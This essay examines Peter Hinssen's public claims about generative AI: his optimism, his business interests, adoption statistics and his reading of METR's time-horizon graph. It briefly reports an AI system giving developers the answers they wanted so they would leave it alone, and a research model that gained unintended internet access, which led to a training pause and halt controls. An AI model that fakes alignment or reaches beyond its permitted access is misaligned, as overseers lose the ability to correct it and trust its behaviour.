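# Peter Hinssen on generative AI since ChatGPT

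## Who Peter Hinssen is and where he speaks about AI

Peter Hinssen is a Flemish engineer, entrepreneur, author and keynote speaker who talks to business audiences about technology and change. He studied computer science, began his career at the telecoms company Alcatel and sold it his first start-up in 1999, as he recounts in *Leading in the Never Normal with Peter Hinssen* (2026), a podcast from the consulting firm Capgemini. According to Lyreco's *Pioneers Podcast*, he has launched and sold three technology ventures. He has taught at London Business School for about fifteen years, teaching one day on technology in a four-week programme for senior executives. Around 2016 he co-founded nexxworks, a company that runs talks, masterclasses and study trips for managers. Generative AI has since become one of his main subjects.

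Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, code or other content in response to a request. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Tilburg University's *ChatGPT* describes it as a chatbot that answers open questions and can take earlier parts of the conversation into account. The underlying techniques already existed, but access to them was new. In Maastricht University's *Why ChatGPT has generated so much hype*, a researcher named Roßmann attributes the attention to the fact that everyone could try it. Tom Braekeleirs (2025) recalls in *Acceptable AI* that organisations had until then treated AI as a gadget for the IT department, and that it now became a topic in many boardrooms, an audience Hinssen had already been addressing for years.

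### The ideas he already had

Five of Hinssen's six books came before ChatGPT. The first, *Business/IT Fusion*, argued that companies should close the gap between their technologists and everyone else; he now calls it too big, too heavy and too academic. *The New Normal*, from about 2011, was about what would happen once digital technology became ordinary. *The Network Always Wins* argued that companies should organise themselves as networks instead of hierarchies. Hinssen admits that early experiments, such as the one at the online shoe retailer Zappos, failed badly. But he thinks the idea may return now that companies have to combine the work of people and AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

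Hinssen's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2017) rests on what he calls "a really, really simple model" in *Peter Hinssen, best selling author, meets Steve Durbin*, an interview for the Information Security Forum, a cybersecurity association. In this model, leaders divide their time between today's business, tomorrow's improvements and the radical, long-term changes of the day after tomorrow, and the first two leave little time for the third. In the Capgemini podcast, one of the hosts puts the split at roughly 93% for today and tomorrow and 7% for the day after tomorrow. Hinssen does not give those figures himself in that conversation.

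*The Phoenix and the Unicorn* supplied the examples Hinssen has used ever since. A unicorn is a young private company worth more than a billion dollars. A phoenix is his term for an old, established company that reinvents itself, and he wrote the book because he was fed up with the applause for unicorns. Walmart is his main case, followed by Microsoft and Disney. *Peter Hinssen*, his speaker page at nexxworks, adds Volvo, Apple, AT&T, the Chinese insurer Ping An and the Swedish lock maker Assa Abloy. The examples are varied enough that most managers in his audiences probably work for a company that could hope to become a phoenix.

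Hinssen calls the present period the Never Normal, meaning that change does not settle into a new stable state. After *The New Normal*, people kept asking him what the next new normal would be. He tried to answer for a while, got tired of it and concluded that there would not be one. The pandemic seems to have convinced him, because he says things only got crazier afterwards. Technology is only one part of the idea. The nexxworks description of his Never Normal keynote also names rising seas, pandemics and the trade conflict between the United States and China, and denies that technology is still the biggest driver of disruption. The idea therefore grew out of Covid-19 more than out of AI, which became evidence for it later. *The New Never Normal*, an undated ISF podcast, presents the surge in AI investment as showing that the change is permanent.

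Hinssen likes to ask audiences whether the turmoil might be the new climate rather than a storm. A company can wait out a temporary disruption by cutting spending, postponing decisions and resuming its old plan afterwards. If the change is permanent, there is nothing to wait for, and a large transformation project with a fixed end state will probably be out of date by the time the company finishes it.

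This works well as a way to unsettle a board, but it is less clear what would count against it, since in the Capgemini interview Hinssen does not say what a return to normal would look like or how anyone might measure the rate of change. The strength of his claim also varies. Opening a human resources conference in October 2024, he described a curve on which new things move slowly at first, then quickly, and "soon, they become normal", according to the report by the organiser, UNLEASH (2024). On that account, technologies do become ordinary, and the only trouble is that the next one arrives so soon. Nine months later, nexxworks' *It's Chess on Steroids* (2025) quotes him as saying that "nothing new will ever feel normal again". That is a much bigger claim, and it is hard to reconcile with his own remark that digital technology did become normal, faster than he had expected.

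### Talks, books and interviews since ChatGPT

No statement by Hinssen about ChatGPT from late 2022 or early 2023 has turned up, though his Forbes articles and LinkedIn posts may well contain some. The earliest item found is an interview at the Information Security Forum's 2023 congress in Rotterdam, which the ISF published as *The Never Normal* on 5 March 2024. It was mainly about work after the pandemic, and AI came up as one of the new technologies that boards had to decide how to approach.

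Hinssen's keynote on AI is called "The Era of Augmented Intelligence". The undated description in Peter Hinssen's *The Era of Augmented Intelligence* divides the talk into four parts. The first covers the history of AI, from its early days through the revival of neural networks to generative AI, and adds some forecasts. The second, "Realities and Responsibilities", deals with myths and limits: models that are hard to interpret, bias, privacy, and the need for governance. The third is a practical guide to how a company gets started, covering its readiness, data quality, choice of technology and the culture it needs. The last, "Phoenix Potential", presents cases of established companies that have used AI to renew themselves.

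Hinssen and Pascal Coppens, a speaker on China, have a joint keynote comparing AI in the West and the East. Hinssen covers the history, the limits and company cases such as Walmart, JPMorgan and McKinsey. Coppens says China made AI a national goal and had more than 250 large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by 2023. The latest year in the keynote's description is 2023, which suggests that they prepared it in late 2023 or in 2024.

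The dates are firmer from mid-2024. On 9 July 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, nexxworks published *AI and the End of Awful* (2024), an ebook by Hinssen and Steven Van Belleghem, a speaker on customer experience. The ebook covers productivity and customer service, as well as the mediocrity that may follow when companies automate dull tasks. In October 2024, Hinssen gave the opening talk at UNLEASH World, the human resources conference.

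In March 2025 he led a one-day AI strategy masterclass in Ghent with Mieke De Ketelaere. nexxworks' programme page, *AI Strategy Masterclass*, advertised 100 places for companies already working with AI. The tone had become more urgent, and nexxworks' report of 21 March, *5 hard truths about implementing AI into your business* (2025), describes AI as a decision for leaders to make now and warns that businesses must adapt or fall behind.

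Hinssen then wrote the foreword to *Acceptable AI*, which he signed in June 2025. The foreword is more careful than the masterclass publicity, and much of it consists of open questions about trust and responsibility. In early July nexxworks reported on a leadership masterclass that he gave with Frederik Anseel, a professor of leadership and business school dean in Sydney. Hinssen discussed students' use of AI, Apple and Google's troubles, Silicon Valley's turn towards weapons and Europe's loss of talent. In September he and Anseel appeared together again on the nexxworks podcast *Never Normal Heroes* (2025).

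According to the same July report, Hinssen used ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as sparring partners for his latest book, though not to write it. The book is almost certainly *The Uncertainty Principle*, his sixth. Hinssen describes it as a hopeful manual for leaders and insists that "slowing down is not the answer".

The fullest interview is the Capgemini podcast of April 2026, which runs for more than an hour with its introduction. In it, he goes through most of his books and says what AI changes in them. The only later item is an article under his name in the Belgian business newspaper De Tijd on 12 October 2026. Drimble's *Liever een raket dan een brandend bushokje* (2026), an entry on a Dutch news aggregator, gives the article's title ("Rather a rocket than a burning bus shelter") and its starting point, that not every child has to become a programmer, but every child should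 find out that people can make technology themselves.

### How he works and what he sells

Hinssen shows about 100 visuals every ten minutes, or one every six seconds, and avoids words on them as far as he can. He spends about two hours a day turning what he has read into slides, because he found that he never went back to bookmarks. The master deck starts empty on 1 January, and by April 2026 it held 2,000 slides, so he had been adding around twenty a day. The method keeps him very current, but it also makes his claims harder to check, since six seconds is hardly enough time to see where a chart's numbers came from.

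Hinssen leads study trips because he believes that reading about a place is no substitute for visiting it. He tries to spend as much time in China as in the San Francisco Bay Area, and he takes executives along. Early in 2026 he brought a private equity group to Silicon Valley for a week, with the heads of some 17 software companies and their chief technology officers. He says the technology officers arrived wondering what they could learn and were shocked by the pace of change there. After the Second World War his grandfather bought a bus in the Netherlands and drove Catholics to the shrine at Lourdes, and Hinssen says he sometimes feels he is in "the new Lourdes" when he has a busload of executives in Silicon Valley. He is joking, but he also describes his work as spreading the positive word about change, so the trips probably encourage enthusiasm more than doubt.

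Hinssen's talks and trips about change are a business, and he would have less to sell if change slowed down or if companies could safely wait. nexxworks' *2040 Masterclass*, a one-day event with Hinssen and three other speakers in April 2026, cost €1,290 per person before tax and had 150 seats, so a full room would have brought in about €193,500. nexxworks' *Flanders Technology Tour*, a three-day tour of technology companies in his own region, cost €4,990 with hotels and meals.

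He also says that he does a lot of work for Google, which sells AI. In a testimonial on *Peter Hinssen*, his page at the Dutch speakers' bureau Speakers Academy, a Google manager calls him a regular speaker at the company's flagship events for its most senior customers. His client list also includes Microsoft and Apple, which are both among the companies he calls phoenixes. In the Capgemini interview he says that Google, too, has to reinvent itself and is doing so well.

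All of this is public, and it has not stopped him from criticising clients. At the July 2025 masterclass he said that Google's dominance was fading and, according to the nexxworks report, that Apple had not had a hit since the iPad. His income depends much more on the story of fast, unavoidable change than on the reputation of any one company, so his claims about speed and what companies lose by waiting need support from people who do not sell the same thing.

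### How far to trust the wording

Most of the record comes from event organisers, podcast hosts, a speakers' bureau and his own company, nexxworks, all of whom have a reason to be kind to him. Hardly any of them press him on his figures. The nexxworks reports need particular care. The account of the July 2025 masterclass by April Dokpesi, a marketing strategist there, mixes short quotations with her own summary, so a sentence outside quotation marks may be hers. UNLEASH's report is independent of nexxworks but is not a transcript either, and it gives "yesterwork", his word for work that a company should have stopped long ago, as "yesterworth".

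The Capgemini transcript is much longer and closer to his speech, but it is machine-generated. Capgemini warns of errors, and there are many. The hand gel Purell appears as "Pirell", and a "meter graph" of how much programming AI can take over is presumably the chart by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The lack of speaker labels is a bigger problem, because a careless reader could attribute one host's belief in a dystopian future to Hinssen.

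The foreword to *Acceptable AI* is the best short text for Hinssen's considered views, since he signed it. Even there, the exact English may not be his, because the book names a translator.

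## Why he presents AI as an opportunity, and what he says about its risks

Hinssen thinks that technology has a worse reputation than it deserves. He told the Capgemini podcast that there is "a little bit too much doom and gloom" around it. He and his partners started nexxworks to tell positive stories about change. He believes that mainstream media and culture dwell on what could go wrong, and he tries to counter this as much as he can. He argues mainly from a view of who builds good things and what they have to believe first, and less from a list of benefits.

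### The case for optimism

When Hinssen studied computer science, everybody around him was excited about technology and read the same dystopian novels. They chuckled at *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and loved films in which everything went wrong. He concludes that engineers are optimistic even though they know the bad scenarios, and that they still want to build something better. When someone on the podcast, apparently one of the hosts, described feeling excited about every new technology while being convinced that it would not end well, Hinssen agreed and added that everybody still wanted to be part of it.

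He gave a fuller version in nexxworks' *We need strategic optimism for building a better future* (2023), his interview with Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine Wired. Kelly believes in "protopia", a world that improves through many changes, each too small to notice at the time, rather than in utopia or dystopia. He argues that people can hardly build a great future they have not imagined, and that they find it much easier to imagine AI going wrong. Hinssen agrees. He expects massive social, environmental and geopolitical problems, but he thinks optimists will build the future because they can picture what it would take to reach a slightly better place, and slight improvements add up.

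Lode Lauwaert, a Flemish philosopher with a much darker view of the risks, supplies some evidence for this argument. Lauwaert (2025), in *Wat niemand ons vertelt (ook ChatGPT niet)* ("What nobody tells us, not even ChatGPT"), credits technology with a good part of the rise in life expectancy and the fall in child mortality and extreme poverty since the Industrial Revolution. He says that AI helped researchers settle on the spike protein as the target for Covid-19 vaccines, which saved crucial time, and that it may one day make cancer a manageable disease. If he is right, delaying AI would cause harm, much of it to sick people.

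This is a good reason to have a hopeful aim, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to reach it. The contrast between cheerful builders and gloomy media is also too simple, because some of the gloom came from people who run the companies building the most advanced AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public warning about extinction in 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

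Hinssen's example of needless alarm is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. He calls it the worst publicity the industry ever gave itself, because experts predicted falling planes and exploding power plants, and then "not even a light bulb went out". One of the hosts, who had worked on the problem for banks, replied that a huge effort had gone into preventing failures. If that effort worked, the warnings were useful even though they looked foolish afterwards, but the conversation did not settle whether it had. Warnings about AI may also look needless if precautions succeed, because there will be few failures to show that they were justified.

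### Less awful, more mediocre

Hinssen is more concrete about benefits in *AI & The End Of Awful* (2024), his ebook with Steven Van Belleghem. They look at how tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot change professional work and dealings with customers, and they expect AI to remove the "awful" parts of both.

Lauwaert gives an everyday example of an awful task, writing a job advertisement. On 6 May 2025, he asked ChatGPT for a 300-word advertisement for a journalist, and within a minute it produced more or less what he had in mind. He says a good one could otherwise take a few hours, and he calls the chore entirely uninteresting.

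Van Belleghem and Hinssen admit that generative AI brings an "unprecedented rise of mediocrity". This is probably because, once anybody can have a passable advertisement in seconds, the terrible ones disappear, but people also have much less reason to write a very good one, and everybody's advertisements start to look alike. When announcing the ebook, Hinssen asks how individuals and organisations will cope with this. To his credit, he raised the problem in mid-2024, in a text that was also meant to get companies interested in AI.

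Customer service has improved more slowly than the title suggests. In Hello Customer's *What if AI makes your customer experience worse, not better*, a podcast released about three and a half years after ChatGPT, Van Belleghem, the ebook's co-author, discusses why consumers have adopted AI en masse while corporate customer service has moved at a "slow crawl". He goes further in Lyreco's *How AI Flattens Customer Journeys And What To Do Instead*, arguing that automation can widen the gap between companies and their customers. So he now treats the end of awful service as something that companies still have to achieve and could get wrong.

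Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology from Leuven who teaches in Vienna, expressed a similar doubt about work. In *‘Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren’*, an April 2026 interview with Hulstaert for the Flemish magazine Knack, he said that greater efficiency usually raises expectations. Email once seemed liberating, but for many people it is now a source of constant pressure. An employee who no longer spends hours writing job advertisements may have to write more of them.

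### The risks he names

On his website, Peter Hinssen promises that his AI keynote will avoid the extremes of hype and "doomism". Part of it covers bias, privacy and models that are hard to interpret. Lauwaert gives examples of these problems: a chatbot that talks more readily about white men than about women of colour, a company that trains its model on personal data without consent, and a bank whose AI refuses a loan for reasons nobody can work out. Hinssen recommends using AI responsibly, with effective governance and ethical frameworks.

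Lauwaert also wants these problems solved, but he thinks they have taken up too much of the debate. In his view, entrepreneurs' talk of benefits and philosophers' talk of bias and transparency have drawn attention away from the much larger dangers of the next generation of systems. His criticism is not aimed at Hinssen, but it fits the keynote quite well.

It fits the July 2025 masterclass less well. According to April Dokpesi's report for nexxworks, Hinssen spoke there about Palantir and Anduril, two American companies leading the move to AI-driven weapons and drones. He said the link between technology and defence "was always there", but was now out in the open and moving faster than ever. He also talked about corporate power. In Dokpesi's summary, the Chinese government has reasserted control over technology giants such as Tencent and Alibaba, while comparable checks are disappearing in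 the West. Amazon and Walmart were exploring their own digital currencies, which raised questions about democratic oversight. Walmart is Hinssen's favourite phoenix, so he worries about the power even of companies he admires.

Dokpesi reports no proposal from Hinssen for restoring those checks, and Hinssen's later remarks on China make it harder to guess what he would want. In the Capgemini interview he admired the "complete alignment" between China's society, government and technology sector, and called it incredible. That alignment may well explain China's speed, but someone worried about democratic oversight would also want to know who decides what everyone is aligned with.

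His view of regulation is similarly practical. In the ISF podcast he argues that technology companies advance faster than any regulatory framework can handle, so businesses cannot rely on compliance alone. They also need scenario planning, which means working out several possible futures and a response to each. This is sensible advice for a company, since a legal tool can still do a lot of damage to the company's customers, but it doesn't settle what a government should do. A legislator who agreed with it might write rules faster, or put more of the duties on developers, who at least know what they are about to release.

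A limited search found no statement by Hinssen on human extinction, loss of control over AI, the 2023 call for a pause or the EU's AI Act. He told Capgemini that technologists have an "insane fear" of things going out of control, and that nobody had full control over the growth of the internet either. But he was talking about companies' IT systems, so it would be unfair to quote the remark as a view on AI takeover.

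The Kelly interview comes closest. Kelly calls both artificial general intelligence (a system with the full range of human abilities) and superintelligence (one far beyond them) romantic science fiction, and he does not believe that an all-encompassing AI will ever usurp humanity. He reasons that engineers always face trade-offs, so models will become more specialised, some for text and others for images or translation. Hinssen reports this without saying whether he agrees. The prediction about specialisation has not held up well. By May 2025 Lauwaert could list more than twenty uses for a single chatbot, including translation, programming, data analysis and music.

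### Whether to slow down

Hinssen's bluntest statement on pace appears in the publisher's description of his book *The Uncertainty Principle*, which came out in November 2025. According to the description, fear, hesitation and avoidance will not solve humanity's technological, geopolitical, social and ecological problems, so slowing down is not the answer and "we must move faster, think bigger". The intended readers are business leaders, and the description does not mention AI laboratories.

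Companies could take longer to adopt existing AI, or laboratories could take longer to develop more powerful AI. By Hinssen's reasoning about the harm of waiting, a company that delays using a chatbot mostly hurts itself. A laboratory that trains a more powerful model has to judge whether it can keep the model under control, and if it judges wrongly, it may harm people who were never its customers. A manager can therefore use the good models already available and still want laboratories to take longer to develop the next one.

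Slower development might even suit Hinssen's audience. Esmee van de Giessen, one of the Capgemini hosts, summed up his thesis as a widening gap between the pace of change outside organisations and their ability to adapt. Hinssen wants companies to close the gap by adapting faster, but it would also narrow if the laboratories slowed down.

The best-known call for a pause, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories for an "immediate pause" to large AI experiments (Hurst, 2023, *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*). A company could have supported that letter and kept using ChatGPT. Hinssen's claim that "slowing down is not the answer" therefore does not contradict the letter if it is advice to companies, but he needs a separate argument if he also means it for laboratories.

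At least one laboratory has since slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now runs such training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

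This imagined case is of limited use, because a short halt to repair a known fault is very different from the general pause that the 2023 letter requested. Hinssen could fairly say that such a laboratory would be noticing a problem, adapting and carrying on, which is roughly what he tells companies to do. He could also say that a longer pause by one laboratory would only let its competitors take the lead. That is a serious objection to one laboratory stopping alone, but it is also the usual argument for an agreement that they all stop together.

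### The Manhattan Project

Whether a laboratory slows down depends partly on its engineers, and Hinssen illustrates how they feel with a story from one of his heroes, the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. As Hinssen retells it to Capgemini, Feynman said that they were building something they knew could destroy the world, but "you had to be there". Hinssen adds that missing the Manhattan Project was probably the worst thing that happened in that war. He can only mean the worst thing for an ambitious physicist, but the line is still startling, given that Lauwaert puts the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki at more than 200,000.

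Hinssen calls this a "little dilemma" and moves on to the good that technology can do. Feynman took it more seriously in later life. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a 1981 BBC interview, he said he had joined the Manhattan Project because Germany might build the bomb first. When Germany was defeated, he no longer had that reason, but it did not occur to him to reconsider what he was doing, and he regarded that failure to think as the immoral part.

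The story's full ending complicates Hinssen's argument about engineers. He is right that they can know the worst scenarios and stay enthusiastic. But Feynman's experience suggests that their enthusiasm can also outlast the reason for the work, and that people absorbed in an exciting project may not notice when it does. Knowing the dystopian novels does not help much with that, but setting a date when somebody has to reconsider whether the project should continue might help.

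### Two Belgian contrasts

Lauwaert shows that an optimist can take these dangers seriously. He calls his first chapter "Worries of a techno-optimist" and says his view of chatbots is very positive. Yet about 80 of the book's roughly 250 pages go to two chapters on concentrated power and superintelligence. Other chapters cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and accidents in a race between companies such as OpenAI and Google. He worries that the computing power, data and chips that make AI useful in medicine could also make it catastrophic, though he dismisses the idea of killer robots out of *The Terminator*.

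He is also impressed by experiments at Anthropic in late 2024, in which an AI system gave its developers the answers they seemed to want so that they would leave it alone. He still does not call for a complete halt to AI. He wants people to make full use of the technology while they find out what the risks are and how to tackle them. He and Hinssen agree about the benefits and about not stopping AI altogether, and disagree mainly about how much time an optimist should spend on the worst cases.

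Coeckelbergh, who joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in February 2026, holds a view further from Hinssen's. He worries that a few billionaires largely determine the future without democratic control. Democracy needs informed citizens, shared facts and a public space for discussion, and he thinks AI can weaken all of these by profiling people and influencing them in ways they hardly notice. He wants developers to build ethics in from the start instead of leaving it to regulators afterwards, although he admits that nobody quite knows yet what ethical AI is. Hinssen's keynote discusses responsibilities before implementation, but a company that buys a finished model is too late to build ethics in from the start.

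Hinssen and Coeckelbergh differ more deeply on how much choice people have. Hinssen likes to describe rapid change as a new climate, which suggests that people can't choose whether it happens. Coeckelbergh insists that technology is not a force of nature and that people can still change its course together. Kelly combines the two positions in his interview. He thinks that artificial minds are inevitable, but that people can decide who owns them, how open they are and how governments regulate them. If Hinssen accepts that, he can still use the climate metaphor for the arrival of AI, but not for its later course, which is what concerns Coeckelbergh.

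He also has a reasonable reply to both philosophers. Most of his listeners are managers who decide how their own companies use AI and have no say in what OpenAI trains next, and frightening them could easily make them do nothing. The reply is weaker when he works for Google, which develops such models itself. He has another point against Coeckelbergh, who himself says that regulation is not enough and that Europe also has to build AI good enough to be a credible alternative and get over its feeling of inferiority. That will take many enthusiastic engineers, and Hinssen is probably better at encouraging them than most philosophers are.

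## His claims about how fast AI spreads and changes work

Much of Hinssen's argument for urgency depends on claims that people can check against data. He made them in talks and interviews rather than in print, so some imprecision is forgivable, but executives may well act on them.

### Students and theses

At the July 2025 masterclass, Hinssen said that "no thesis is written without AI anymore" and that he had never seen a technology adopted so fast. nexxworks adds, without quoting him, that nearly all students took up generative AI within two years.

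Surveys from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, largely support him. In February 2025, about 27 months after ChatGPT's release, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that the share of UK undergraduates using generative AI for assessments had risen from 53% to 88% in a year. The next survey, *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), put it at 94%. Each survey covered just over 1,000 students.

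Hinssen's "no thesis" was a fairly small exaggeration, since 88% of students used AI and about one in eight did not. But the surveys cover all assessed work, so a student who once asked ChatGPT to explain a concept counts as much as one who used it throughout a dissertation. Freeman found that the most common uses were explaining concepts, summarising articles and suggesting research ideas. The share of students who put AI-generated text directly into their work has risen only slowly, according to The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026). Hinssen's claim is roughly right if it means that students get some help from AI with their theses, but would be badly wrong if it meant that AI writes them.

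Regular use was also less common than "nearly all" suggests. In June 2025, a month before Hinssen spoke, the German higher education centre CHE (2025) reported that about two thirds of students in Germany used AI tools at least once a week and a quarter used them daily. A search found no comparable percentage for Belgium. The Leuven student paper Veto (2025) wrote that use was reaching astronomical proportions, but that many students felt that admitting to AI use in a master's thesis was asking for a summons. If students elsewhere feel the same, surveys may understate how much they use AI.

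Hinssen said he had never seen a technology adopted so fast. By his count he has spent 33 years in technology, so his comparison includes the web and the smartphone. He is probably right if adoption means trying something. ChatGPT was free to try and ran on devices people already owned, whereas a household in the 1990s had to buy a computer and arrange a connection before it could go online. But trying ChatGPT was therefore a much smaller commitment, which makes its faster adoption less impressive. A fairer test would compare the technologies at the same age and on the same measure, such as the share of people who use each one every working day.

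### Employees and companies

In autumn 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, only 12% of employed American adults used AI daily in their jobs, according to a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 workers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nearly half used it at least a few times a year, up from 21% in 2023.

By August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week and 16% daily. How widespread AI appears therefore depends on which frequency of use is counted. Use also varied widely by industry. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks.

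Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using a different threshold. Their paper, *AI and Time at Work*, reports a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, in which 55% of workers did not use AI for their work even once a month. The time saved was even more unevenly distributed than use. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight hours a week or more accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

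The figures for companies are lower still. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Yet 49% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI. Both numbers can be right because a count of businesses gives a five-person plumbing firm the same weight as Walmart, while a survey of employees gives large employers more weight. Employees may also say yes when their company has only bought a few licences.

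Hinssen's claim therefore holds for students and people trying AI out, but it is a poor description of companies, the ones he advises. His student example may still matter to them. nexxworks presents it as a warning that young people who grew up with AI are about to enter the workforce, and that older colleagues will have to adapt or fall behind. That seems a reasonable expectation about recruits, but their employers won't necessarily change as quickly, since a student can start using a chatbot in an evening without an IT department's approval.

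### What the METR graph measures

In the April 2026 Capgemini interview, Hinssen said that programming had changed fundamentally since November 2025. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors, he said, the amount of work that AI could automate had grown from "10, 20 minutes" to "a full day to two days". He was describing a graph that he said everybody in Silicon Valley was looking at, almost certainly METR's. He said a friend at OpenAI had never shipped so much software and hadn't written a line of it himself. He also described a man in his fifties, hired by a private equity firm, who asks a software company on Monday what it plans to build in the next six months, works on his laptop for two days, and then tells the company he has already built it.

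METR's graph shows each model's time horizon. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, especially long ones, it uses estimates instead. It then runs the AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

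METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

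In January 2026 METR revised its estimates after expanding its task collection from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The table gives the 50% horizons around the date Hinssen chose. The later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | METR first published an estimate | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
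| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2 h 2 min | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h |

Hinssen's end point is good. Twelve hours is one and a half working days, and Opus 4.6 was the latest Claude model on METR's list when he spoke. But his starting point is much too low. The best models just before Opus 4.5 had horizons of two or three hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour in early 2025. On the revised figures, the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. Going from 20 minutes to one eight-hour day would be a factor of 24, and the most extreme reading of his numbers implies a factor of 96.

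He may have mixed up two versions of the graph. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed four times out of five. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted at the time, in *tdko's Shortform*, that this horizon was 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for the best models before it. "10, 20 minutes" fits those figures much better. If he did mix them up, he took his starting figure from this stricter measure and his final figure from the easier one. Opus 4.5 made hardly any difference on the stricter measure, with a horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

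The graph does not clearly show a "fundamental shift" in November 2025 either. In METR's revised estimates, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so models were already improving very fast. Still, Hinssen was right to be impressed. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March, when Opus 4.6 was already halfway there, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. A programmer could easily experience steady improvement as a sudden change, because an assistant that was slightly too unreliable to trust one month may be worth using the next.

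### How far to trust the graph

The exact hours are very uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had measured human times for just 5 of them. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, with more allowance for uncertain human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports Hinssen's general point more than his numbers.

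Equal multiples on the graph do not always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ surprisingly little in difficulty for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Hinssen starts at 10 or 20 minutes, so the growth he describes includes some of this easier range.

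His word "automation" is more misleading than his numbers. To a manager, a day of automation sounds like a day's work that nobody has to do any more. One of the graph's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that a time horizon of a given length does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are hard to spot. Horizons also vary by field. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

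METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and they require no knowledge of a particular company. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, not someone who has worked on the same system for years. By contrast, Hinssen's man in his fifties understands the older systems, and each company has told him what it is working on, so his two days with a laptop are evidence of what AI can do when an experienced engineer directs it.

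The newest results show the same pattern. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. "A full day to two days" was therefore already out of date seven months after the interview. But METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

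AI models also fell short in tests on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, extrapolations based on METR's graph give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google sees. He is criticizing other people's extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, but executives who hear about "two days of automation" are likely to extrapolate in much the same way.

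### The 10% and the 100%

Hinssen was more cautious about jobs. "Maybe only 10% of jobs will disappear, but 100% of jobs will change," he said at the March 2025 masterclass. The nexxworks report gives no source or timeframe for either number. In the Capgemini interview a year later, he called AI's effect on work massive and escalating but gave no new percentage.

Hinssen gives no date for the 10%, so the claim can hardly be proved wrong, since a job that survives until 2035 may still disappear in 2040. It is also unclear whether he subtracts the new jobs that AI creates. A lasting fall in employment in the occupations where AI is most useful would support him if it occurred mainly at companies that use AI and not at similar ones that don't. If employment in those occupations did not fall over a decade in which companies used AI heavily, that would count against him.

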